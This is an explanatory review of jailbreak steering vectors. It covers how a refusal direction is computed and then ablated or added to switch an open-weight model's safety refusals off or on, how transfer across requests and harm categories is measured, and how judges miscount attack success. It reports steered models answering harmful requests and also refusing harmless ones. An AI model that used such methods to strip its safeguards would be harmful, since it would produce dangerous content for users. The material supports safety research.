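# How far jailbreak steering vectors transfer across requests, languages, fine-tuned versions and model families

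## Refusal, activations and steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed direction in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into a reply. Adding that direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing it from them, changes the model's behavior. Some steering vectors affect refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. If using one makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, it is a jailbreak steering vector. A jailbreak is any method that gets a model past its safety training.

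Researchers usually compute such a vector from one model, using one collection of requests in one language. A steering vector is only a few thousand numbers long and anyone can copy it, so the risk of sharing one depends on how well it works in other settings. If a vector from one model worked on every other, it could be used to attack them all, but sharing a vector that works only in its original setting gives attackers very little.

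### Open weights and the training that teaches refusal

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to its input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on the release of advanced models, uses "open-weight" for models whose developers publish these numbers so that other people can reuse and modify them. Users of a closed-weight model can only send and receive text through the company's interface. Researchers outside the companies that own closed models can therefore run steering experiments only on open-weight models.

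The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad stages in building a chat assistant. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of varied text over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text. It may well continue a question with another question, and it does not refuse harmful requests, because it has not been trained to. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. This produces a chat model, which follows instructions but refuses some of them.

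Chat models also take their input in a particular format. Software inserts special markers before and after the user's request to show where the request ends and the model's reply should begin. Much of the refusal signal appears in the model's activations at the closing markers.

### Layers and activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most of the models discussed here. Each layer reads the current lists, computes something from them and adds its result:

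new list = old list + what the layer contributes

Each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can stay available to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer. We can think of the list as a point in space. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, and three give a point in a room. Nobody can picture the space for a list of several thousand numbers, but distance, direction and angle still have exact meanings there. The length of the list depends on the model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,536 numbers for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

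Much research on model internals starts from the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. If this holds for a given concept, moving an activation along its direction should strengthen or weaken the concept and change the model's behaviour accordingly. Refusal is one of the best-studied cases.

### The refusal direction as a difference of two means

To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the activation at the same layer and the same token position each time. Averaging the activations within each set gives two points. The refusal direction is the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one:

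r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ stands for the mean activation over a set of requests. Researchers call this technique difference of means. Averaging does the useful work here. Individual requests differ in topic, length and wording, and over many requests those differences largely cancel, while whatever consistently separates the harmful set from the harmless one remains.

Take an invented model whose activations have only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the activations (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The refusal direction is then

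r = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4)

The arrow has length 5, since 3² + 4² = 25. Dividing it by 5 gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and points the same way. One of the two interventions below uses the arrow's length, and the other uses only its direction.

### Addition and ablation

Addition shifts an activation x along the refusal direction:

x′ = x + α r

The number α sets the strength of the shift. With α = 1, the harmless activation (3, 0) moves to (6, 4), the same point as one of the harmful activations. If refusal depends on this direction, the model should now refuse a harmless request. With α = −1, the shift reverses, so the harmful activation (6, 4) moves to (3, 0) and the model should comply. Real activations don't match this exactly.

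Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The dot in x · r̂ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products, which measures how far x extends along r̂. For the harmful mean (5, 5) this gives 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, and subtracting 7 times (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The harmless mean (2, 1) extends only 2 units along r̂, and subtracting 2 times (0.6, 0.8) leaves the same point. Because the two averages coincide after ablation, a later layer that relied on position along this direction can no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests.

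Both operations change the model's activations while it runs, so someone who can only send it text and read its replies cannot perform them.

The backward shift and ablation both suppress refusal, but the shift disturbs the activations of innocent requests more. Shifting the harmless activation (3, 0) backwards by the full arrow moves it 5 units to (0, −4), far from both groups, while ablation moves it only 1.8 units. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports the same contrast in Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. It uses a loss score that tracks how well the model predicts text of the kind it normally writes, with lower scores being better. The untouched model scored 0.195, compared with 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under the backward shift.

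### The 2024 experiment

Steering vectors are older than this work. *Genesis Steering* (2026) traces them to activation addition and contrastive activation addition, which build directions from differences between activations. Arditi and colleagues added the claim that one direction per model is enough to switch refusal off and on, and supported it with evidence from 13 open-weight chat models. These came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

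For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions just after the user's text. From these candidates they kept the one that best suppressed refusal on a separate small set of requests, provided that adding it also caused refusal and that removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless requests.

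They then tested the chosen direction in two ways. First, they ablated it at every layer and gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include fraud, malware and disinformation. They scored the replies by counting stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and by having a separate classifier model judge whether each reply was safe. Without ablation, the models refused nearly every request. Ablation reduced refusals in Llama-3 8B from 95% of requests to 1%, and the share of replies judged safe from 97% to 15%.

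A reply that isn't a refusal can still be harmless, as the gap between 1% and 15% shows. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one altered model explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

In the other half of the test, they added the direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. If only ablation had worked, the direction might have been only one of many parts that refusal needs. The addition result strongly suggests that the direction can also produce refusal by itself.

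The altered models kept most of their general abilities, losing less than one percentage point on average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, with a few exceptions. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. They also proved that a permanent edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as ablation at run time, so a person can share the intervention either as a vector or as an altered copy of the whole model.

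The direction's effect depended on surrounding text even in the model it came from. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% when it saw only the request. Adding Llama-2's default system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to be safe and ethical, cut the figure to 22.6%. Qwen 7B's rate hardly changed with its own system prompt (74.8% without, 79.2% with) or with Llama-2's (75.5%). The researchers could not explain the difference. This matters for transfer because a few sentences of context undid most of the effect in one family and almost none of it in another.

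Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for untested models, especially larger ones and proprietary frontier models. Their method for choosing the direction relies on rules of thumb, and they call their work an existence proof, not a study of how best to extract such a direction. They consider each of their measures of coherence flawed in some way. They also don't know what the direction means. They call it the "refusal direction" because of its effect, but it could equally represent "harm" or "danger".

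### What later work changed

Later work has built on and qualified the 2024 finding that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that each control refusal, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, found different directions for different kinds of refusal. The 2024 finding has held up better for refusal of harmful requests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested two fairly small chat models and again found that a single direction is enough to control these refusals. But even five directions together failed to control refusal when the model refused harmless questions because its instructions told it to refuse everything. The safest reading of the 2024 finding is therefore that one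 direction is enough for safety refusals, even if other directions also control them.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three chat models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the closing markers that follow it. Activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the markers grouped by whether the model was going to refuse. Leaving out the closing markers cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

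The difference of means at one position gives a harmfulness direction, and at the other a refusal direction. In Llama-2 the two are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction increasingly changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

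The refusal direction seems to control whether a model declines a request more than whether it recognises the request as harmful. When a jailbreak steering vector makes a model comply, the model may still register internally that the request is harmful.

### Four kinds of transfer

In a 2024 experiment, Arditi and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each of 13 chat models and tested each direction in the model it came from. Finding a refusal direction in every model does not show that one model's direction works in another.

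The least demanding kind of transfer is to new requests, and the experiment already includes some of it, because the 100 test requests did not overlap with the 128 that produced the direction. A harder test is whether a vector derived from requests about hacking, for example, also makes the model comply with requests about hate speech. Transfer across languages is a separate question. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, notes that the original demonstration was in English.

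A vector might also transfer between versions of one model. One such version is the base model, where Arditi and colleagues found that the direction already separates harmful from harmless text. Others are the many derivatives that people make by fine-tuning a released model, merging it with another or compressing it. These versions usually share the layout of their activations, so one can test the vector on them directly.

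A steering vector from one model family may be impossible to add directly to the activations of another. A vector of 1,536 numbers cannot be added to an activation of 5,120, and even when the lengths match, the same position may play a different role in each model. Transferring a vector therefore requires a map between the models, which is a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same texts.

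## What it means for a steering vector to transfer, and how it is measured

Researchers who report that a steering vector transfers may mean that it points in roughly the same direction as the vector they would find in the new setting, that applying it there changes the model's behavior, or that it works as well there as a vector computed in that setting. People often treat these claims as the same, though the first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

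The source is the setting where a vector is computed, and the target is the setting where it is applied. A transferred vector is compared with the native direction, which is computed in the target itself.

### Similar directions, different effects

Geometric similarity is the easiest of these to measure because it requires two vectors and no generated text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for vectors in opposite directions. A high cosine similarity makes a change in behaviour plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

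*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares several steering vectors for faithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that reflects what drove the model's answer. Each vector came from prompts with a different kind of cue. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

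*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a much larger test on ordinary tasks such as giving antonyms and plurals. Nadaf wrote each of 12 tasks in eight wordings, derived a vector from each wording, and added it while the same model read a different wording. This made 4,032 pairings across six models. Each model had thousands of cases where the two wordings' vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but the transferred vector gave the right answer less than 40% of the time. Many of those vectors also worked poorly in their own wording, so the low accuracy was not only a failure of transfer. How well a vector worked in its own wording strongly predicted how well it transferred, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer accuracy.

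Part of the reason is geometric. A vector of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to the native direction extends 0.8 along that direction and 0.6 at right angles to it, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The sideways part also changes the activations, and the cosine doesn't measure the effect of that change.

Vectors that point in different directions can also have the same effect, as the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2 do. Nadaf cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour. A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence that a vector will fail in the target.

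A vector that changes behaviour may still be much less effective than the best one available. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studies models that send each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The researchers computed a steering vector for each expert and picked the one most similar to the refusal direction of the whole layer. That vector could steer refusal in most of the models and under most of the system prompts, but on average it achieved only 60% of the attack success rate of the layer's own direction. Both vectors came from the same model, so the experiment does not test transfer, but a vector moved between settings can lose effectiveness in the same way.

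### What counts as a high cosine

For two vectors a and b, the cosine is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Length drops out, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine of exactly 1, even though adding the longer vector disturbs the model ten times as much.

Two random directions often have a large cosine in two dimensions, but almost never in thousands of dimensions. If we scale directions a and b to length 1, each of their d entries has a typical size of 1/√d, so each product in a · b has a size of about 1/d. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum of all d is only about √d times as large as one product, or √d × 1/d = 1/√d. This is the standard deviation of the cosine. With 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero.

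A small cosine similarity can still be far from chance. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a persona vector had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The same comparisons with a random direction all gave cosines below 0.05 in absolute value.

Random directions are too lenient a baseline for vectors computed from real activations. Suppose that two unrelated steering vectors are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). The first coordinate comes from something both sets of prompts share by accident, such as blunter wording in the harmful examples, and the other two represent what each vector is supposed to capture. The intended parts are at right angles, yet the cosine between the full vectors is 9/25 = 0.36, more than 20 times the typical size for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

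The closest measurement of this effect comes from speech. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) derived emotion vectors from recordings by ten speakers. Building the vectors from separate halves of the speakers showed that roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions had come from the shared voices. The anger vector from one half had a cosine of only 0.65 with the anger vector from the other half, which gives a realistic upper limit for such comparisons, and 0.60 with the vector for surprise. A refusal study that uses the same requests, or translations of them, in source and target runs a similar risk of inflated similarity. Its cosines are easier to interpret when compared with the similarity of unrelated directions computed from the same texts and the similarity of two native directions computed from separate halves of the data.

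### Measuring the change in behaviour

To measure behavioural transfer, researchers apply the source's vector in the target and examine the outputs. For a jailbreak steering vector, the basic measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge classes as answered. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model.

The compliance rate after steering means little without the rate before it. A model that already answers 90% of harmful requests can't gain more than 10 points, however good the vector is. This is a ceiling effect. The normalised effect corrects for it by measuring how much of the remaining room the vector closes:

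normalised effect = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Three invented cases show how it behaves.

| Compliance before | Compliance after | Change | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.85 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.50 |

The top two rows both end at a compliance of 0.90, so reporting only final compliance would make their vectors look equally strong. In the bottom row, the vector made the model refuse more often. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) uses this measure to compare languages in which one model's starting compliance ranges from 5% to 92%.

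The correction becomes unstable when the model already complies with nearly every request before steering. If it complies with 95 of 100, only five refusals remain, and one changed reply moves the normalised effect by 0.2. The measure also has no lower limit. A fall in compliance from 0.95 to 0.85 gives −2. If the model complies with every request before steering, the normalised effect is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

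### Comparing with the native direction

The retention ratio shows how much of the native direction's effect survives the move:

retention ratio = effect of the transferred vector / effect of the native direction

Suppose a target model complies with 5% of harmful requests without steering, 90% when steered with its native direction, and 60% when steered with a transferred vector. The effects are 0.85 and 0.55, so the ratio of transferred to native effect is 0.65. Normalised effects give the same ratio because both vectors start from the same baseline, so the room for improvement cancels. Dividing the raw compliance rates gives a different ratio, which can be badly misleading. If the target complied with 40% of requests before steering, a transferred vector that did nothing would still appear to retain 0.40/0.90, or 44%, of the native rate.

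Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, define a version of this ratio that uses a range of steering strengths. Each of their prompts offers the model two answers, one of which shows the trait the vector should encourage. They measure how far the model favours that answer at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fit a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the vector's "steerability". A transferred vector's "relative steerability" is its slope divided by the native vector's slope. Testing several strengths makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky setting.

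A retention ratio is hard to interpret without the native effect. If the native direction raises compliance by 0.02 and the transferred one by 0.03, the ratio is 1.5, but neither vector works. Vectors that do work can also give ratios above 1. For plurals in Llama-3.1 8B, Nadaf's transferred vectors averaged 88.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the native ones. This can happen because the native direction is found by running a particular recipe on the target, and that recipe may miss the best direction.

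A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues tested 40 sets of prompts and found that, for several of them, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on nearly half the inputs. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore succeed on quite different requests.

### Controls for a transfer claim

Disturbing a model's activations can by itself weaken its refusals, so a rise in compliance may have nothing to do with what the source and target share. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards a trait labelled "Self-Awareness" raised the success rate of harmful requests from 4% to 42%. A similar rise from a transferred refusal vector would therefore not be enough to show that the source and target share a refusal mechanism.

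The standard safeguard is to repeat the test with a random direction of equal size. Several random directions are better than one, because a single draw may be unusually harmful or harmless. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) rightly compares the native direction, the transferred one and a random one in the same experiment. Controls for the map between models are a separate matter.

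A random vector of equal length is a good control for addition, because a vector's length determines how much it changes the activations. It is a weaker control for ablation, which ignores length. Activations have only a tiny component along a random direction, for the same reason that random cosines are tiny, so ablating one changes very little and the refusal direction will almost always have a larger effect. A stricter control would ablate a direction from an unrelated contrast, such as questions against statements, that removes a similar amount from the activations.

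The test requests also need to be different from those that produced the vector, or a good score may reflect details of those particular requests. The vector's layer and strength should likewise be chosen on separate requests, because trying many combinations on the test requests and reporting the best one inflates the result. For example, if 20 settings all truly give 10% compliance, and each is tested on 100 requests with independent errors, the best of the 20 will typically score about 16% by luck.

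To avoid choosing the layer on test data, Tan and colleagues split each dataset into 40% for deriving the vector, 10% for choosing the layer and 50% for testing. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) chooses the layer and then the strength on validation data, requires the model to keep its general abilities, and fixes both settings before the final test. Nadaf reports the best accuracy over every layer and strength tried, so those accuracies are probably somewhat too high for both native and transferred vectors.

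Finally, the outputs have to make sense. Strong steering can reduce a model to repeating one word, which contains no refusal and so could be miscounted as a successful jailbreak. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) discard a reply if it has fewer than five tokens, if it repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model finds the text extremely improbable. At one layer, this removed about 24% of the replies.

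The measured compliance rate also depends on how researchers count incoherent replies. Say a vector produces 45 real answers, 15 refusals and 40 pieces of gibberish. Compliance is 85% if everything except a refusal counts, 75% if the gibberish is dropped from the total, and 45% if it counts as failure. The 45% figure is the most relevant to an attacker because it is the share of all attempts that produce a real answer.

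### When judges disagree

All of these measures depend on correctly telling a refusal from an answer. The simplest method is a keyword classifier, which only looks for stock refusal phrases. Khan and colleagues checked theirs against an independent judge on 160 outputs, using vectors meant to strengthen refusal at eight steering strengths from zero upwards. The judge labelled 80 outputs as refusals. The classifier flagged 47 outputs, 46 of which the judge had also labelled as refusals. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that were refusals, was therefore 97.9%, and its recall, the share of refusals that it flagged, was 57.5%.

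Most of the 34 missed refusals were soft ones, which decline without a stock phrase, for example by objecting that the request perpetuates a harmful stereotype. The keyword count classed 71% of the outputs as non-refusals, compared with 50% for the judge. Khan and colleagues balanced the sample between refusals and other replies, so neither figure is the model's usual rate. Agreement fell to 60% at the second-highest strength and to 50% at the highest, where many outputs had collapsed into repetition. A jailbreak vector that only made refusals less formulaic could look successful by a keyword count.

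Keyword lists can also undercount successful attacks. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ablated the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B and scored the same 520 replies with eight automated evaluators. Attack success was 83.1% by their keyword list, between 90.4% and 97.1% by six of the others, and 65.8% by OpenAI's moderation tool. The keyword list probably gave a lower figure than most in part because it includes "never" and "is not", which a fully compliant answer can easily contain.

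No human labelled those 520 replies, so nobody knows which figure is most accurate. For a different attack, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, one of the researchers labelled every reply by hand. The evaluators' agreement with those labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was error, as when the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Some arose because evaluators apply different standards. A keyword list only checks whether the model declined, while other evaluators check whether the text is unsafe or carries out the request. A joke article written in response to a request for fake news can pass one of these tests and fail another.

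A judge model can be biased even when it mostly agrees with human raters. Two human raters agreed with Bosco and Srinivasan's main judge 94.8% of the time, although agreement among their four judge models was only 72.8%. The main judge's few mistakes all overstated the success of attacks. Bosco and Srinivasan point out that this makes their results for a defence conservative, but the same bias makes a transferred jailbreak vector look more effective than it is.

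Using one judge for both the native and the transferred vector cancels some of this error if the two produce similar kinds of replies. Large differences are fairly reliable whichever judge is used. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators ranked ablation above the other attack, by 58 to 91 points. Small differences are unreliable because they can change direction from one judge to another. Under the other attack, one evaluator rated Llama-2 as 2.5 points more vulnerable than Llama-3, and another rated it as 4.2 points less vulnerable. If a transferred vector scores a few points below the native vector, the whole gap may be due to the judge.

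## Transfer across requests and harm categories

A steering vector is computed from a particular set of prompts and can capture any feature they share. A refusal direction computed from requests about weapons might weaken refusal of all harmful requests, or it might depend on features specific to the weapons requests. In practice, some directions switch off refusal across nearly every harm category, while others have almost no effect, even on requests like those they were computed from.

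### Changing the text around a question

In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested how well steering vectors still work when the prompt changes. They used two chat models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen-1.5 14B, and their 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of which covered a single trait or opinion. In two of their four tests, they computed each vector from the plain questions and applied it to questions whose user message also included an instruction encouraging or discouraging the trait. In the other two, they computed each vector from questions with a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and applied it to questions whose user message did the opposite.

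Where steering worked well on the plain questions, it tended to work well on the altered ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen (1 means identical order). On average the vectors had less effect on the altered questions, and the loss was larger for Qwen. Traits that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a correlation of 0.77 on plain questions and 0.59 on altered ones. Tan and colleagues concluded that success depends mostly on the dataset used to build a vector and less on the model.

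They also found that vectors transferred somewhat better between two settings when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both. This is a drawback for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do, and a jailbreak is an extreme case of that. However, the study used multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions around them, so it gives only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

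Some of the vectors also reflected accidental features of their prompts. For certain traits, steering worked much better when the desired answer was labelled "A" than when it was labelled "B", or the reverse, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vectors.

### Vectors computed from jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt surrounds a harmful request with text that gets the model to answer it, for instance by asking the model to play an amoral character or by forbidding it to apologise. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) asked whether different kinds of jailbreak have the same effect inside a model. They used 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind that worked well, they computed a vector by averaging the difference between the model's activations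 on the same request with and without the jailbreak text. Unlike a refusal direction, each vector is computed from two versions of the same harmful request.

The vectors all had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and subtracted each vector in turn while the model answered. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. One vector came from strings of gibberish that an algorithm had optimised separately for each request. In the three models where they tested it, subtracting this vector stopped every jailbreak, including those written in ordinary English.

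Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of the jailbreaks working, so disturbing the activations was enough to stop about a third of them, sometimes by ruining the output. With one role-play jailbreak, the random vector cut the success rate on Qwen to 30%, but only because the model produced chopped-off fragments. Subtracting the jailbreak vectors mostly led to direct refusals.

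Adding the vectors is closer to what an attacker would do. When Ball and colleagues added them while the models answered 70 harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of the requests, compared with 0% to 19% with a random vector. Both the lowest and highest rates with the jailbreak vectors came from Qwen, so the effect can vary widely between vectors even within one model.

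One possible explanation is that all these jailbreaks make the request look less harmful to the model. Most of the successful ones reduced the activations' similarity to a harmfulness direction. But the kinds that reduced it most were not the most successful, and in Qwen an "evil confidant" prompt succeeded 97% of the time with a fairly small reduction. Ball and colleagues therefore think jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

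### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous. They may lack the necessary information, or be unable to do what the user asks. Joad and colleagues compared refusal directions from eleven categories in three chat models: Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven of the categories concern safety or content policy:

- general safety, from a moderation dataset called WildGuardMix
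- hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice, from a test set called SORRY-Bench
- a further set of safety requests, from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out
- dangerous requests alongside harmless ones that sound dangerous, from XSTest

The other four categories, also from CoCoNot, cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each category, Joad and colleagues computed the difference of means between 32 of its requests and 32 harmless ones.

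In Gemma, the directions fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for the other four categories. Cosine similarities between directions typically ranged from 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, but the direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13 with the general safety direction and −0.06 with the XSTest direction.

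The differences are much too large to be sampling noise. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from fresh samples of requests in the same category, the average cosine between versions was above 0.95 in every case. However, all the categories except XSTest used harmless prompts from the same pool, which probably makes their directions look more alike.

Differences in topic don't explain the clusters well either. When a language model labelled the subject of each request, every category covered many subjects. Joad and colleagues then rewrote requests to keep their subject but invite a different kind of refusal. Safety requests rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities produced a new direction, and steering Gemma with it raised the number of refusals that cited its abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the six kinds of rewriting didn't shift refusals towards the intended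 type, so this is only partial evidence that the directions track the reason for refusing.

### Adding any of the directions causes refusal

Joad and colleagues added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. In Gemma, all eleven directions raised refusal of both groups to between 92% and 100%. Results in the other two models were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen refusing about half of each group.

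They conclude that the directions work like a single control knob for refusal. That conclusion rests partly on a ceiling effect, since the steered models refused nearly everything. At a moderate steering strength, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts, depending on the direction, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts varied more, from 38% with some directions to 82% with the direction for unqualified advice. The safety directions generally reached the ceiling sooner than the other four.

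The wording of the refusals also depended on the direction. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction from requests that treat it as a person, it refused by explaining that it was an AI without the relevant abilities. The direction from incomplete requests mostly made it say that it didn't understand. The pattern was less consistent in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction produced safety refusals more often than any other kind.

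### How different directions can have the same effect

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose that refusal depends only on how far an activation extends along one axis, w. Take two steering vectors of length 1 that each extend 0.7 along w, and whose remaining parts are unrelated. The remaining parts contribute almost nothing to the cosine similarity, so it is

cos = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

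This is in the middle of the range that both Joad and colleagues and Ball and colleagues measured. Adding either vector at strength α moves the activation 0.7α along w, so both have the same effect on whether the model refuses. The rest of each vector could still affect how the refusal reads. A vector that extends only 0.3 along w would need about 2.3 times the strength (0.7/0.3) to have the same effect on refusal, which would explain why some directions reach the ceiling only at higher strengths.

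Ablation behaves differently because it has no strength to turn up. Say an activation extends 10 units along w and not at all in other directions. It then extends 7 units along a vector v that has a cosine of 0.7 with w. Removing those 7 units takes away 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 units along w and leaves 5.1. In general, ablating v removes a fraction c² of the signal, where c is the cosine between v and w:

| Cosine with the refusal axis | Signal removed by ablation | Signal left |
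|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 91% |

Repeating the ablation at the next layer doesn't remove any more, because what is left has no component along v. Two directions can therefore cause refusal equally well when added but differ greatly in how much refusal they remove when ablated. A real model's refusal is unlikely to depend on one axis so simply, but the example shows why success with addition is weak evidence that ablation will work, and jailbreaks more often use ablation.

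Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. Steering with the average of the ten features most associated with refusal in a category also mostly raised refusal in Gemma and Llama, though less smoothly in Llama. When they listed the 1,000 Gemma features most associated with each category, any two lists shared between 731 and 977 features. The paper reports that about 880 features are common to all eleven lists, which can't be right if one pair shares only 731, but the overlap is large either way. Lists this long include many features that have little to do with refusal, so the steering result is better evidence for a shared part.

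### Removing the directions gives a different picture

Joad and colleagues tested ablation on harmful and otherwise unsuitable requests that the model had refused before the intervention, drawn from all eleven categories. They measured the share that it stopped refusing, which isn't the same as the share it answered harmfully.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
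| Single category, median of eleven | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
| Pooled from all categories, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Pooled from all categories, best of five samples | 63.8% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| From two filtered selections of prompts, best result | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The paper's main table labels the figures in its bottom row as results for a direction pooled from all eleven categories, but the appendix shows that they come from two other selections. The Qwen figure comes from WildGuardMix requests filtered by the dataset's refusal labels, and the Llama and Gemma figures come from short questions that the model had refused plainly. The pooled direction did much worse, though it still beat most of the single-category directions. Its results also depended heavily on the sample. In Qwen, five pooled directions built in the same way removed between 17% and 64% of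 refusals.

Many of the single-category directions failed even on requests from their own category, so their failure on other categories is not clear evidence of poor transfer. In Gemma, removing the hate-speech direction changed the outcome for only one of 227 requests from all categories, including hate speech.

A comparison within one dataset, WildGuardMix, supports the same conclusion. Removing the general safety direction, which came from 32 harmful requests, eliminated only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Removing a direction from a different selection of 32 harmful requests eliminated 75.8%. The choice of requests to average mattered far more than including a mixture of harm categories.

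Some single-category directions were exceptions. Removing the XSTest direction eliminated most refusals in Qwen (the paper reports 73.5% in one table and 91.8% in another) but only a few percent in Gemma.

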